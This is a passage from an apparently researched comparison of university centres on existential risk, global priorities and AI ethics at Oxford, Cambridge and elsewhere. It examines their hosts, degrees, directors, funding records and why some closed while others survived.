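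- **A general ban on hiring.** The faculty was still appointing researchers on outside money in late 2020 and was advertising for more a year later.

- **Hostility to longtermism or effective altruism.** GPI was at least as committed to longtermism as FHI was, and Greaves had co-written one of the main papers defending it. From 2021 it had offices in Trajan House too.

- **Objections to the donor.** Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both institutes.

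- **The lack of teaching.** GPI's fellowships came with no teaching load either.

The amount of work FHI created may still have been a problem for the faculty. But fifteen researchers on four-year contracts need about four new contracts a year, far fewer than FHI needed at its peak. If the faculty could handle a recruitment round for GPI in late 2021, it could presumably have handled a small one for FHI once FHI had shrunk.

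The two institutes also fared differently when administrators left. GPI's research manager resigned in 2021, and GPI put a project on hold until it could hire a successor, which in January 2022 it still expected to be able to do. When Singh left FHI in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time employee.

The remaining explanations concern how the two institutes worked and who led them. GPI published the same kind of philosophy as the faculty's own members, and its fellows applied for the same jobs as other young philosophers. Their job description included helping with the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British universities' research. Any of this could have made the faculty more willing to help GPI.

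Conventional scholarship probably eased GPI's relations with the faculty. It may also have helped that Greaves was a different sort of director from Bostrom, and that GPI was smaller than FHI and grew more slowly. Nobody from the faculty or GPI has published an account of their relations, so the evidence that they were good is mostly that GPI kept hiring and nobody complained in public.

### Vivalt's plans and the closure

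Eva Vivalt, an economist, took leave from the University of Toronto to become GPI's next director. Her earlier research had compared estimates of the effects of development programmes, such as bed nets against malaria and cash transfers, and found that the results varied a great deal from place to place. If effects are hard to predict in such a well-studied field, they should be even harder to predict elsewhere. One of her priorities was therefore research on how to make decisions under uncertainty, Vivalt wrote in April 2023 in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

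She also wanted more empirical economics and a larger network of economists at other universities. GPI was already trying to expand into psychology, and its philosophers and economists were considering what they could contribute on AI.

GPI published new research agendas on 29 November 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry. A reader asked whether their broader range of subjects was related to money. Vivalt replied that she had resigned for personal reasons. Adam Bales, one of the philosophers who had arrived in 2021, would be acting director.

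She agreed that funding had become tighter, and said this suggested "some recalibration and different decisions on the margin". But she thought the reader had exaggerated GPI's dependence on Open Philanthropy. GPI's early finances support her view, since by late 2019 it had received £3 million from other private donors, compared with £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy. She also warned against reading too much into the dates of grants. The latest grant listed on Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* page is from October 2023, but a grant can pay for work many years later.

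The reader had also mentioned a decision about the Global Priorities Fellowship, a programme for doctoral students. Vivalt said GPI had decided to run it less often mainly because it took up a massive amount of researchers' time at one point in the year. GPI had also found that the few strongest participants accounted for much more of the benefit than the average participant, so a smaller and more selective programme would lose little. The reader accepted her corrections.

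Vivalt explained the broader agenda mainly by saying that GPI had written it for researchers elsewhere. She described economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs", since most of the work GPI supported in those subjects took place at other institutions. Professors are scattered across universities, and each department wants a mixture of specialisms, so no single institute can employ most of the people in a field. Postdoctoral researchers also move on to faculty jobs. She saw the amount of work now happening elsewhere as a sign that the field had matured.

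The idea of work moving elsewhere was older than the funding problem, though someone leaving an institute with less money than before might be expected to take a positive view of it. In 2017 Hutchinson guessed that GPI should help to start centres at other universities rather than become very large itself. GPI also put a lot of effort into involving outside researchers from the beginning. In the academic year 2020–21, 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside GPI came to its online workshops.

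The phrase "in the interim" suggests that Vivalt expected the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) to have another permanent director. Instead, GPI closed at the end of July 2025, eight months after publishing the agendas. GPI lists its publications on its closing page and says that interested researchers will continue to explore many of its questions, but it gives no reason for closing. Neither the university nor the faculty seems to have published one.

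Vivalt's comments don't explain why GPI closed, because she made them before the closure and was answering a question about something else. Going by the public record, GPI could have closed because it was short of money, because it couldn't find a director, because the faculty decided to close it, or because its own staff decided that the work could go on without an institute.

GPI had done well by ordinary academic standards, but this had not given it a permanent income. It had hosted 20 workshops and published papers in leading journals, and young economists from its predoctoral programme had gone on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

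In 2017 Hutchinson estimated that endowing one permanent post would cost about £5 million. At a 3% annual return, that yields £150,000 a year, enough for a £75,000 salary and £75,000 in overheads. GPI would have needed about £75 million to make all 15 of its research posts permanent, roughly what James Martin gave to the whole university in 2005.

Hutchinson expected donors to find this case hard to accept, especially effective altruists, who would consider what a non-profit could do with the same money. GPI had also applied for large academic grants with little success, though she thought this was partly because it rushed the applications.

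### The Uehiro centre's new institute

The Uehiro Centre, the third of the faculty's large centres, had a more patient donor. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese non-profit, had supported it since 2003. In October 2024 the university used another gift from the foundation to replace the centre with the Uehiro Oxford Institute, whose founding director is the philosopher Roger Crisp.

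The gift pays for postdoctoral fellowships, senior appointments and graduate scholarships, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Humanities launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024). The university called the gift "transformative" but did not announce the amount or say whether any of the posts would be permanent. The foundation has endowed permanent scholarships in practical ethics at St Cross College and has supported the university since 1999, according to St Cross College's *Generous donation endows further scholarships in Practical Ethics at St Cross*.

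The new institute's subjects overlap with those of the two that closed. The Uehiro Oxford Institute proposes on its *About Us* page to study how humanity should prepare for the next pandemic, how to prevent future wars and what people today owe to future generations. But it also covers many other questions in practical ethics, such as online manipulation and the nature of well-being. The institute publishes a journal, advises organisations on ethical problems and offers a master's degree, whereas neither FHI nor GPI had a degree of its own.

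With the change of name, the institute also moved from the Faculty of Philosophy to the Humanities Division, one level above. According to Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024), the move reflects the need for several disciplines to address ethical problems. Hutchinson said in 2017 that a centre at Oxford had to be in a faculty, but this seems no longer to be true, if it ever was.

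FHI might have liked the same arrangement, since most of its researchers were not philosophers by the end. But the Uehiro move doesn't show that FHI could have done the same, because a division that receives a new gift and a friendly institute is in an easier position than one that has to take over a dispute.

By August 2025 all three of the large centres had gone from the faculty, within sixteen months of one another. The timing is the only evidence that the philosophers had decided to remove them, but the Uehiro institute left with new funding and still has close links to the faculty. The faculty also housed new research on AI in the same period.

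### AI ethics and AI governance

The Institute for Ethics in AI, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, came out of a much larger gift. Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million for a new humanities centre, and the title of TechHQ's *Oxford £150m donation will fund ethical AI research* suggests that research on the ethics of AI was part of the plan. The money was mostly for a building to house seven faculties, including Philosophy, and a library, so the size of the gift is a poor guide to how many philosophers the institute can employ. The institute was still open when GPI closed.

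Its subject sounds close to FHI's, but some of FHI's admirers did not see it as a replacement. In the LessWrong forum discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one commenter saw some overlap in scope but did not think the two did the same sort of research. Another thought GPI was the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. A few fans' opinions are a poor guide to the quality of either institute's work, but they suggest that "AI ethics" and "risks from AI" can be quite different fields. The faculty could therefore welcome one without having changed its mind about the other.

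Some work closer to FHI's continues at Oxford outside philosophy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies how governments and companies should manage AI, and a few people with past links to FHI have worked there. It belongs to the Oxford Martin School, an early supporter of FHI. Regardless of the philosophers' views of FHI, Oxford as a whole seems to have remained willing to house research on the dangers of AI.

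It is harder to tell why some of these centres stayed open. The Uehiro institute and GPI both did conventional philosophy, but the Uehiro institute also had a donor that had funded it for more than twenty years, a master's degree and a broader subject. The Institute for Ethics in AI was founded with part of a gift that was also meant to pay for rehousing much of the humanities. There are so few centres, and they differ in so many ways, that nobody can tell from Oxford alone whether a degree course would have saved GPI or whether it just needed a richer donor.

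## Cambridge and other universities

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies many of the same dangers that FHI did, and an FHI manager helped set it up. It has never belonged to a philosophy faculty and is still open after fourteen years. Its history is therefore useful for judging how much of FHI's trouble came from its host.

### A centre announced before it had money

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, and Tallinn was a programmer who had helped build Skype. They announced the centre that November, before it had an office or any long-term funding, and spent much of the next year looking for both.

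Price asked FHI for help. In January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council, a public funder, for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom were to lead it with the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The application had passed two rounds by that summer, but the final decision was still months away. Meanwhile, a donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and work on more grant applications.

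Tallinn's money also paid FHI for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so that FHI could hire part-time staff to do some of his work. As a manager at FHI, Ó hÉigeartaigh had met monthly with a faculty administrator, which made it easier for the institute to operate within Oxford. He ran CSER during its first months as a working centre and then became its executive director. He was good at dealing with a university, so some of the difference between the two centres may be due to his move rather than to Cambridge.

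CSER's early advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the geneticist George Church. An advisory board doesn't fund a centre, but a university would probably be more reluctant to close one with such well-known advisers.

### A host used to temporary projects

CSER's first host was the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which agreed in 2013 to house it and provide logistical support. CRASSH exists to bring disciplines together. It has no undergraduate course to staff, and new projects there don't have to meet the standards of any single discipline.

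That suited CSER's research, which CRASSH's *About CSER* lists as biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI and the management of extreme technological risk. The Faculty of Philosophy would have been an obvious alternative, since Price was a philosopher, but it would have had trouble judging most of this research. It was also small, and would have had to employ biologists and climate researchers, much as Oxford's philosophy faculty did.

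CRASSH also helped CSER's founders win a much larger grant. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded Cambridge £10 million for a centre on the future of AI. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) quotes Price as saying that the proposal could not have succeeded without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". Praise in press releases is often polite, but a host that helps with a bid across four universities is still very different from one that struggles to put a small grant into an account.

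Nobody from CRASSH seems to have published an account of hosting CSER. The evidence that relations were good comes mostly from CSER itself and from the absence of complaints.

CSER's next large step was a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity that Trinity College set up to support research in the university. Other donors matched the grant, and this money, together with new and renewed grants, was to fund CSER from 2019 to 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes described this in *Fundraising Success* as the point when CSER went from a start-up to an established part of the university.

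The ten donors thanked by name for supporting CSER include some that specialise in existential risk, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Others include an environmental foundation, a venture capital firm and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which supports research on a wide range of scientific and spiritual questions. This shows that CSER could interest donors with no particular attachment to effective altruism, although the list doesn't give amounts, and one donor could have provided most of the money.

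CSER was less established than the announcement implied, though. Its funding still had an end date, and the university's next reorganisation came about a year before that date.

### The move into a larger institute

The Institute for Technology and Humanity opened in November 2023, bringing together CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers both build and study AI systems. The institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. A school at Cambridge is a group of faculties and other institutions, so CSER now sits at about the same administrative level as the Uehiro Oxford Institute has since it moved from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy to the Humanities Division.

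The university said it merged the three centres because new technologies need to be studied from several disciplines at once. Deborah Prentice, the vice-chancellor, said the institute showed that Cambridge was "rising to this challenge". This was a much warmer public endorsement than Oxford gave FHI in its last years. But the launch article is publicity, and it doesn't discuss contracts, budgets or who can appoint staff. The centres may have wanted to work together, or the university may have wanted fewer small units to administer, and both could easily be true.

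In its launch notice, the Institute for Technology and Humanity promised the centres a home and an "umbrella structure" while they continued their existing work. What this means in practice is clearer from a June 2026 job advert, in which the institute sought a manager to run its administration, including budgets, recruitment, office space and support for grants. The institute was spending about £6 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026).

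The manager has a permanent post and reports to the deputy secretary of the School of Arts and Humanities. FHI had to rely on a faculty office that also served the rest of the faculty. Three centres with £6 million between them can justify a full-time manager with a team, and the work continues when one centre's grant ends.

In return, CSER has less control over its own affairs. Its jobs are now advertised under the institute's name, and the school's human resources team handles questions about the hiring process, while CSER's staff answer questions about the work. This suggests that CSER chooses whom it wants and the institute and the school do the hiring. If they disagreed with CSER, they could presumably slow an appointment down, as Oxford's faculty did.

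Stephen Cave, who directed the Institute for Technology and Humanity at its launch, is now one of its co-directors and also the academic director of the Leverhulme centre. CSER's director has no such role in the institute, according to its staff list. This could matter if the centres competed for the same money, but there is no public sign of a dispute over funding.

### A degree in global risk

CSER offered no degree of its own for its first thirteen years. In July 2024 the university's General Board approved an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, and the first students arrived in autumn 2025.

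The Degree Committee for the Faculty of Philosophy recommended the approval, according to *Regulations for Examinations* (2024) in the Cambridge University Reporter, the university's official record. So although CSER had avoided being hosted by the philosophers, it still needed their committee to get a degree. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI got its own MPhil approved in the same notice through the committee for modern languages and linguistics. Evidently, a unit without faculty status can teach at Cambridge if a faculty will sponsor the course.

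Full-time students take one year and part-time students take two. The regulations require:

- two research essays of up to 5,000 words each;

- a portfolio of up to 2,500 words about a practical exercise, including the student's own reflections on it;

- a talk of up to 20 minutes on the dissertation while it is still in progress;

- a dissertation of up to 12,000 words.

An interdisciplinary committee for the arts and humanities approves the subjects. Students learn methods for studying extreme risks and ways to reduce them, and the University of Cambridge also wants them to recognise "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in this research. Researchers who make claims about events nobody has seen need standards for what counts as a good argument, and examiners have to write those standards down.

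The university has since added a doctorate in the same subject. Both courses are accepting applications until 8 December 2026 for entry in October 2027, so the university expects to teach them for at least another year or two. A part-time master's student starting in 2027 would finish in 2029, and a doctoral student would finish later.

Having students gives CSER some protection that FHI never had, because Cambridge would have to find other people to teach and supervise them if it let all the centre's contracts expire. A university can still stop admitting students and let the last ones finish, or ask other departments to supervise them. But closing a course takes a few years, which gives a centre time to look for another host.

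Teaching has also changed the jobs that CSER can offer. In early 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised for an assistant professor in global risk and resilience, who would teach and examine on the MPhil as well as do research. Charlotte Hammer already had a similar title, specialising in health security, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page by the university's Centre for Science and Policy. The Institute for Technology and Humanity has hired six new faculty members across its three centres, including CSER, to teach as well as do research.

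Researchers with experience of lecturing and examining have a better chance of a job in an ordinary department, and CSER can now give some of its staff that experience. GPI instead tried to help its fellows' careers by giving them time to publish on conventional topics.

The university describes the MPhil as popular, but it doesn't seem to have published how many students take it or how much of their fees CSER receives. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the course pays for its teachers or depends on research funding and donations.

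### A permanent chair and three-year contracts

The strongest sign of permanence at CSER is an endowed chair, the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. Carl Feinberg, an American software entrepreneur, gave several million dollars to create it. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University".

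Feinberg knew CSER through his friend Rees. He discussed the gift with Rees and Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, and the university's American fundraising office helped arrange it. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* presents the gift as an example of good cooperation between academics and fundraisers. FHI's hosts, by contrast, had stopped it from raising money.

This is the clearest case of a senior patron making a difference. Rees was born in 1942 and will not be able to speak up for CSER indefinitely, just as James Martin could not speak up for FHI after his death in 2013. An endowment turns some of Rees's influence into income that will outlast him. But a chair supports only one professor, perhaps with some help, so most of CSER's researchers will still need other funding.

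Much at CSER remains insecure. The assistant professorship has funding for three years "in the first instance", although its title suggests the start of a permanent career. The latest starting date was 1 September 2026, so this initial funding would run out by the end of August 2029. In April 2026, CSER also advertised for a researcher to help civil servants find and use academic research more easily. That post is part of a programme paid for by UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, and has funding until 31 July 2029, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

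Both contracts could be extended, and two posts are a small sample. But CSER will probably need new money for some of its staff around the summer of 2029, including for the teaching post, although the university has committed to the degree itself for longer.

CSER's directors have also changed often. Catherine Rhodes became executive director around the time of the Isaac Newton grant, and Ó hÉigeartaigh moved to a shared directorship and a project on AI. He was later interim director, according to *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*, an announcement on the EA Forum.

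Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over in July 2023. CSER (2023) said he had long experience of running interdisciplinary research, including a programme at Columbia on planetary threats. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had helped fund a five-year position for the new director. According to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), CSER could not have recruited anyone without that support.

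Connelly stayed for less than two of the five years. Sonja Amadae, a political scientist with a tenured post at the University of Helsinki, replaced him in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. Neither CSER nor the university seems to have explained the change in public, and there are many ordinary reasons for a professor to go home. (Amadae's page also gives her the title of Professor of International and Global History. That was Connelly's title at Columbia, so it may be left over from him.)

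CSER has shown that it can survive the departure of a director. FHI never had to, because it had the same director for all of its nineteen years, and its reputation, its relations with the faculty and eventually its suspended leadership all depended on him. Changing directors does have drawbacks, since a new director needs time to learn how the university works and donors like to know whom they are supporting.

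### The Leverhulme centre after ten years

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began as a proposal that Ó hÉigeartaigh developed at CSER. It opened in October 2016 with Price as its academic director. It had partners at Oxford, led by Bostrom, at Imperial College London, led by Murray Shanahan, and at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell.

The £10 million was to last ten years. The centre's founders expected it to pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts across the four universities, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the grant's length would help researchers have lasting careers in the subject. He also wrote that the centre would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of it.

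Leverhulme centres can receive up to £1 million a year for five to ten years, according to *Restricted Call*, a notice by C2D3, Cambridge's centre for data-driven research. The AI centre's grant was therefore about the most generous the scheme currently allows, but it was still temporary. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, described the grant as the centre's core funding, so most of the original plan depended on a single source with a known end date.

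The tenth anniversary of the opening was in October 2026. The last payments could come somewhat later, because the founders did not expect the first researchers to start until about April 2017. Neither Cambridge nor the trust seems to have announced a renewal.

The trust has meanwhile funded a new centre on a similar subject at Durham University. In October 2025, Durham's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025) announced the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, a ten-year project led by the geographer Louise Amoore. The trust is evidently still interested in AI and society, but its money seems meant for starting centres, and a university that wants to keep one open for another ten years has to find the money itself.

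Cambridge does seem to want to keep this centre. In February 2026 it advertised a two-year research post, starting in May, on how people think about the moral status of digital minds, according to the University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026). The contract runs until 2028, well past the tenth anniversary. The centre also has a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

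Teaching is one source of support after the grant ends. Several years before it was due to end, the centre started a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society. By 2023 the course's students included senior people from large technology companies, lawyers, artists and National Health Service staff. The centre had also just launched a full-time MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. Mid-career professionals often have employers who can pay fees, so a course like the part-time master's may be easier to sustain than one in a subject with few obvious jobs.

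The centre is also asking for gifts, and the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites philanthropists and companies to become partners. Company money could cause problems for researchers who study the ethics of those companies' products, though the university gives no details of any company funding.

The institute's size may also help. The Leverhulme grant averaged £1 million a year, some of which went to the partner universities. Losing it would leave a gap equal to less than a sixth of the Institute for Technology and Humanity's current spending, and an institute of that size can absorb part of the loss for a while. A centre on its own would have had to replace nearly all of its core funding at once.

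The centre's focus has changed. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh described the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI as its core, with nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons at the edges. The university's list of topics now includes feminist AI, injustice, democracy and the natural environment, along with long-term questions. Oxford no longer appears among the partners, probably partly because Bostrom's institute closed.

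A centre can therefore survive while spending less time on the risks it was founded to study. CSER has shifted its focus less, but its new degree and endowed chair both have "global risk" in their titles rather than "existential risk". The broader phrase is easier to explain to a university committee or a future employer. Students on the MPhil still study existential risk, so this change may be mostly in name.

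### Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and Heidelberg

Other universities have put similar work in different parts of the university. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley belongs to computer science. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, founded it in 2016 to find ways of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. Much of its research takes the form of ordinary computer science. Its doctoral students earn their degrees in an established department, publish at the field's main conferences and can get jobs in universities or industry. Berkeley also remains one of the Leverhulme centre's two partners.

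The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started around 2020 as a collaboration between professors and students, based at an international security research centre. Stephen Luby, who studies infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, led it. They taught a course for first-year undergraduates on how to prevent human extinction. The initiative needed few full-time researchers because much of its work was teaching, conferences and student fellowships.

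The astrophysicist Daniel Holz directs the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago. He has helped to set the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks humanity is to catastrophe. He and the sociologist James Evans have taught an undergraduate course called "Are We Doomed?". As at Stanford, students can enter the field through research fellowships.

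Heidelberg's Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies (CAPAS) is the most unusual of the four. It opened in 2021 with money from the German federal research ministry, which supports a series of humanities centres for limited periods. Its founding directors were Robert Folger, a scholar of Romance literature, and Thomas Meier, an archaeologist. CAPAS studies how people have imagined and lived through the end of their world, from the collapse of past societies to modern films. Visiting fellows do much of the research, and few of them would describe their aim as reducing the probability of extinction.

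The leaders of all four had professorships in established subjects. If a grant ended, Russell would still have his post in computer science and Holz his in physics, and they could continue on a smaller scale with their students. Most of FHI's researchers had no such post. A group of a few professors and many students also creates less work for its university than one with forty researchers on short contracts.

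These arrangements also have weaknesses. A laboratory that depends on one professor's interest may decline when that professor retires or turns to something else, and students graduate. State funding may protect CAPAS from private donors' changes of mind, but the ministry's support is also limited, and a government can change its priorities.

All four seem to have been running in early 2025, when the Berkeley centre was about nine years old and the others were much younger. GPI, which had good academic standing, closed at seven, an age most of the four had not yet reached.

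### Which differences go with survival

Several differences separate the centres that have closed from those that remain. None of them is a reliable guide to what made the difference.

Whether a host has enough administrators for a centre and wants it there probably matters more than the type of host. Philosophy faculties can differ on both. FHI and GPI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, while CSER's host was designed for interdisciplinary work. But Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI also belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy and was still open when GPI closed, and Cambridge's philosophers helped CSER get its degree programme.

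CSER, the Leverhulme centre and the Uehiro Oxford Institute all have their own degrees, and neither of the closed institutes did. But CSER's MPhil can't explain the centre's survival up to 2025, because CSER had already lasted thirteen years when its first master's students arrived. A university is also more likely to approve a degree for a centre it already intends to keep. The MPhil was therefore largely a result of CSER's survival, though it may protect the centre from now on.

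Senior patrons helped CSER attract attention and an endowment. FHI also had a patron, Martin, and continued to grow for several years after he died. GPI had supporters among prominent philosophers and economists. A professor who can introduce donors can help a centre a great deal, but nobody has shown that the closed institutes would have survived with more such supporters.

Breadth of subject is no better at distinguishing the centres that survived from those that closed. CSER studies pandemics, volcanoes, climate change and AI, and the Leverhulme centre now covers most questions about AI and society. But FHI also worked on pandemics and AI, as well as human enhancement and the distant future, and often changed topics. GPI was narrower and, as far as outsiders can tell, had much better relations with its faculty.

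There are too few cases to conclude much more. If each of these four differences is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the six centres at Oxford and Cambridge can cover at most six of them. The differences also tend to occur together, since a centre with a respected patron finds it easier to attract a good host, and a good host can help it start a degree. Adding the four universities abroad helps little, because their centres are mostly young and differ from the British ones in size, legal arrangements and purpose. The comparison also omits small groups that disappeared before anyone noticed them.

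The comparison also depends on when it is made. CSER is now fourteen years old, the age FHI reached in 2019. FHI then had about forty staff and the largest grant in its history, and its prospects would have looked among the best of any of the centres.

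## Funding records: who paid and on what terms

FHI had more money in 2019 than ever before, but much of it was unspent when the centre closed five years later. The main awards to FHI and GPI are public because their largest funder publishes its grants and Sandberg lists FHI's income in his final report. The records for CSER are less complete. For all three centres, it is easier to find what donors gave than how much money was left at the end.

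### From £400,000 a year to a £13 million grant

FHI cost little to run for most of its first decade. According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study the effects of future technology. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg says that 60% of FHI's income for 2005–2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

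These sums add up to about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. The split can't be complete, because it leaves out an EU-funded project on human enhancement from 2006 to 2008 and the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015. The European Research Council also awarded €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty.

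By early 2017 FHI was spending about £1 million a year. Most of this came from academic grants, which were large, irregular and hard to predict, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave FHI £1.62 million that March. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, or about sixteen months' spending. This would let it offer someone a job before hearing whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants.

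In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million for FHI over three years (Sandberg gives £13.3 million), then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. That is up to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what FHI had been spending in total. The largest parts were for the Research Scholars Programme, biosecurity and the AI governance team, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*.

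Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records a further grant to FHI of $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020. Good Ventures, a foundation that publishes many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists another of £1.3 million for future research scholars that spring. The eight awards on Open Philanthropy's list for FHI total $20.4 million.

### Measuring funder concentration

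Squaring each funder's share of a centre's income and adding up the squares gives one measure of how much the centre depends on a few funders. Economists use the same index to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. A centre with a single funder scores 1, and one with four equal funders scores 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score.

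For Sandberg's split of FHI's early income, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, equivalent to a little over two equal funders. This counts the private donors as a single funder. If there were very many of them, each giving a tiny amount, their part of the sum would be close to zero and the index would be about 0.40.

The table repeats the calculation for the later major grants. It converts dollars at $1.29 to the pound, the rate implied by Open Philanthropy's first grant to GPI in 2018, and euros at €1.15 to the pound, the rate in the University of Oxford's *2026/27 budget key assumptions* (2026).

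| Funder | Award | In pounds | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 and 2018 | £1.6m + £13.3m | £14.90m | 82.6% | 0.683 |
| European Research Council | €2m | £1.74m | 9.6% | 0.009 |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | £1.40m | 7.7% | 0.006 |
| Total | | £18.04m | 100% | 0.70 |

An index of 0.70 is equivalent to having about 1.4 equal funders. It falls to about 0.63 if the 2018 grant is counted as only the $12.25 million that Open Philanthropy committed. Counting all eight Open Philanthropy awards and adding the nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed in the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry brings it back to 0.70. Under all three calculations, FHI had clearly become more dependent on one donor.

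The index does not show that FHI had become less secure. Without Open Philanthropy, the index for the two remaining funders in the table would be about 0.51, which looks healthier, but FHI would have had £3.1 million instead of £18 million. The index also leaves out how long each grant lasts, what the centre may spend it on and whether another donor could replace it.

Whether a funder is inside or outside the university also matters. In its early years, FHI's largest funder was the Martin School, which is part of Oxford and had a reason to defend the institute. Open Philanthropy was an outside funder based in San Francisco, and the vice-chancellor reportedly reacted badly when it approached her.

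### A donor's renewal and a host's permission

A centre funded by grants depends on its donors to renew them and on its host for permission to spend the money. FHI had built up a reserve in case of trouble with renewals, but the reserve was little use when the institute couldn't hire anyone.

The faculty's limited capacity to process hiring had already slowed FHI's spending of the 2018 grant, so some money would probably have been left over even without a freeze. Ough notes that new staff had to fit into Oxford's pay structure, so FHI could not spend the grant faster by offering higher salaries.

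The terms of the grant made this worse. Open Philanthropy made part of the £13.4 million conditional on successful hiring. It had committed $12.25 million, about £9.5 million at the rate used above, leaving nearly £4 million uncommitted. It last updated the committed figure in January 2021, after the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring. Some of the unspent money may therefore never have reached Oxford. Neither the university nor the donor seems to have published how much was left when FHI closed, or what happened to it.

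A donor has good reason to pay only for filled posts, but this condition meant that the faculty's restrictions on hiring at FHI could also reduce its income.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, to be paid via the University of Oxford, according to Good Ventures. This seems inconsistent with a complete freeze on fundraising from 2020, though the faculty may have made an exception or agreed to the application before the freeze. Either way, FHI's largest donor was still willing to fund it while it was losing staff, so a shortage of donors can't explain that part of its decline.

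Open Philanthropy published its reservations about FHI in 2017, a year before it offered more money than the faculty had ever received in a single gift. It thought that junior researchers had too little guidance, that much of FHI's best work was Bostrom's own, and that the institute had limited policy experience and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. It did not mention the faculty's capacity to hire, but FHI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so sensitive remarks about the host may have been kept private.

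A written agreement with Oxford about hiring might have helped FHI more than its last few million pounds of funding. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through a charity outside the university.

### The grants to the Global Priorities Institute

GPI had the same host and the same main donor, but its faculty let it hire, so its grants are a clearer example of dependence on renewal. Open Philanthropy lists six awards to GPI, totalling $17.6 million.

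| Date | Amount | Term | Paid through |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 | Five years | Americans for Oxford |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | – | University of Oxford |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 | Four years | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 | Two years | – |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | – | Effective Ventures Foundation |
| October 2023 | £2,395,000 | – | Effective Ventures Foundation and University of Oxford |

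Open Philanthropy paid its first grant to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in annual instalments, according to *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy says GPI planned to use the second grant to hire more early-career researchers without tenure. Each new grant therefore tended to leave a larger institute for the next one to support.

The grant dates suggest that GPI may have closed because its money was running out and nobody had renewed it. Counted from the month of the award, the four-year grant that Good Ventures lists for 2021 ran out in June 2025, and GPI closed at the end of July. The two-year grant of August 2022 that Open Philanthropy describes would have ended in August 2024. But Vivalt's warning about grant dates applies here, GPI had other donors, and the last awards in the table have no stated term.

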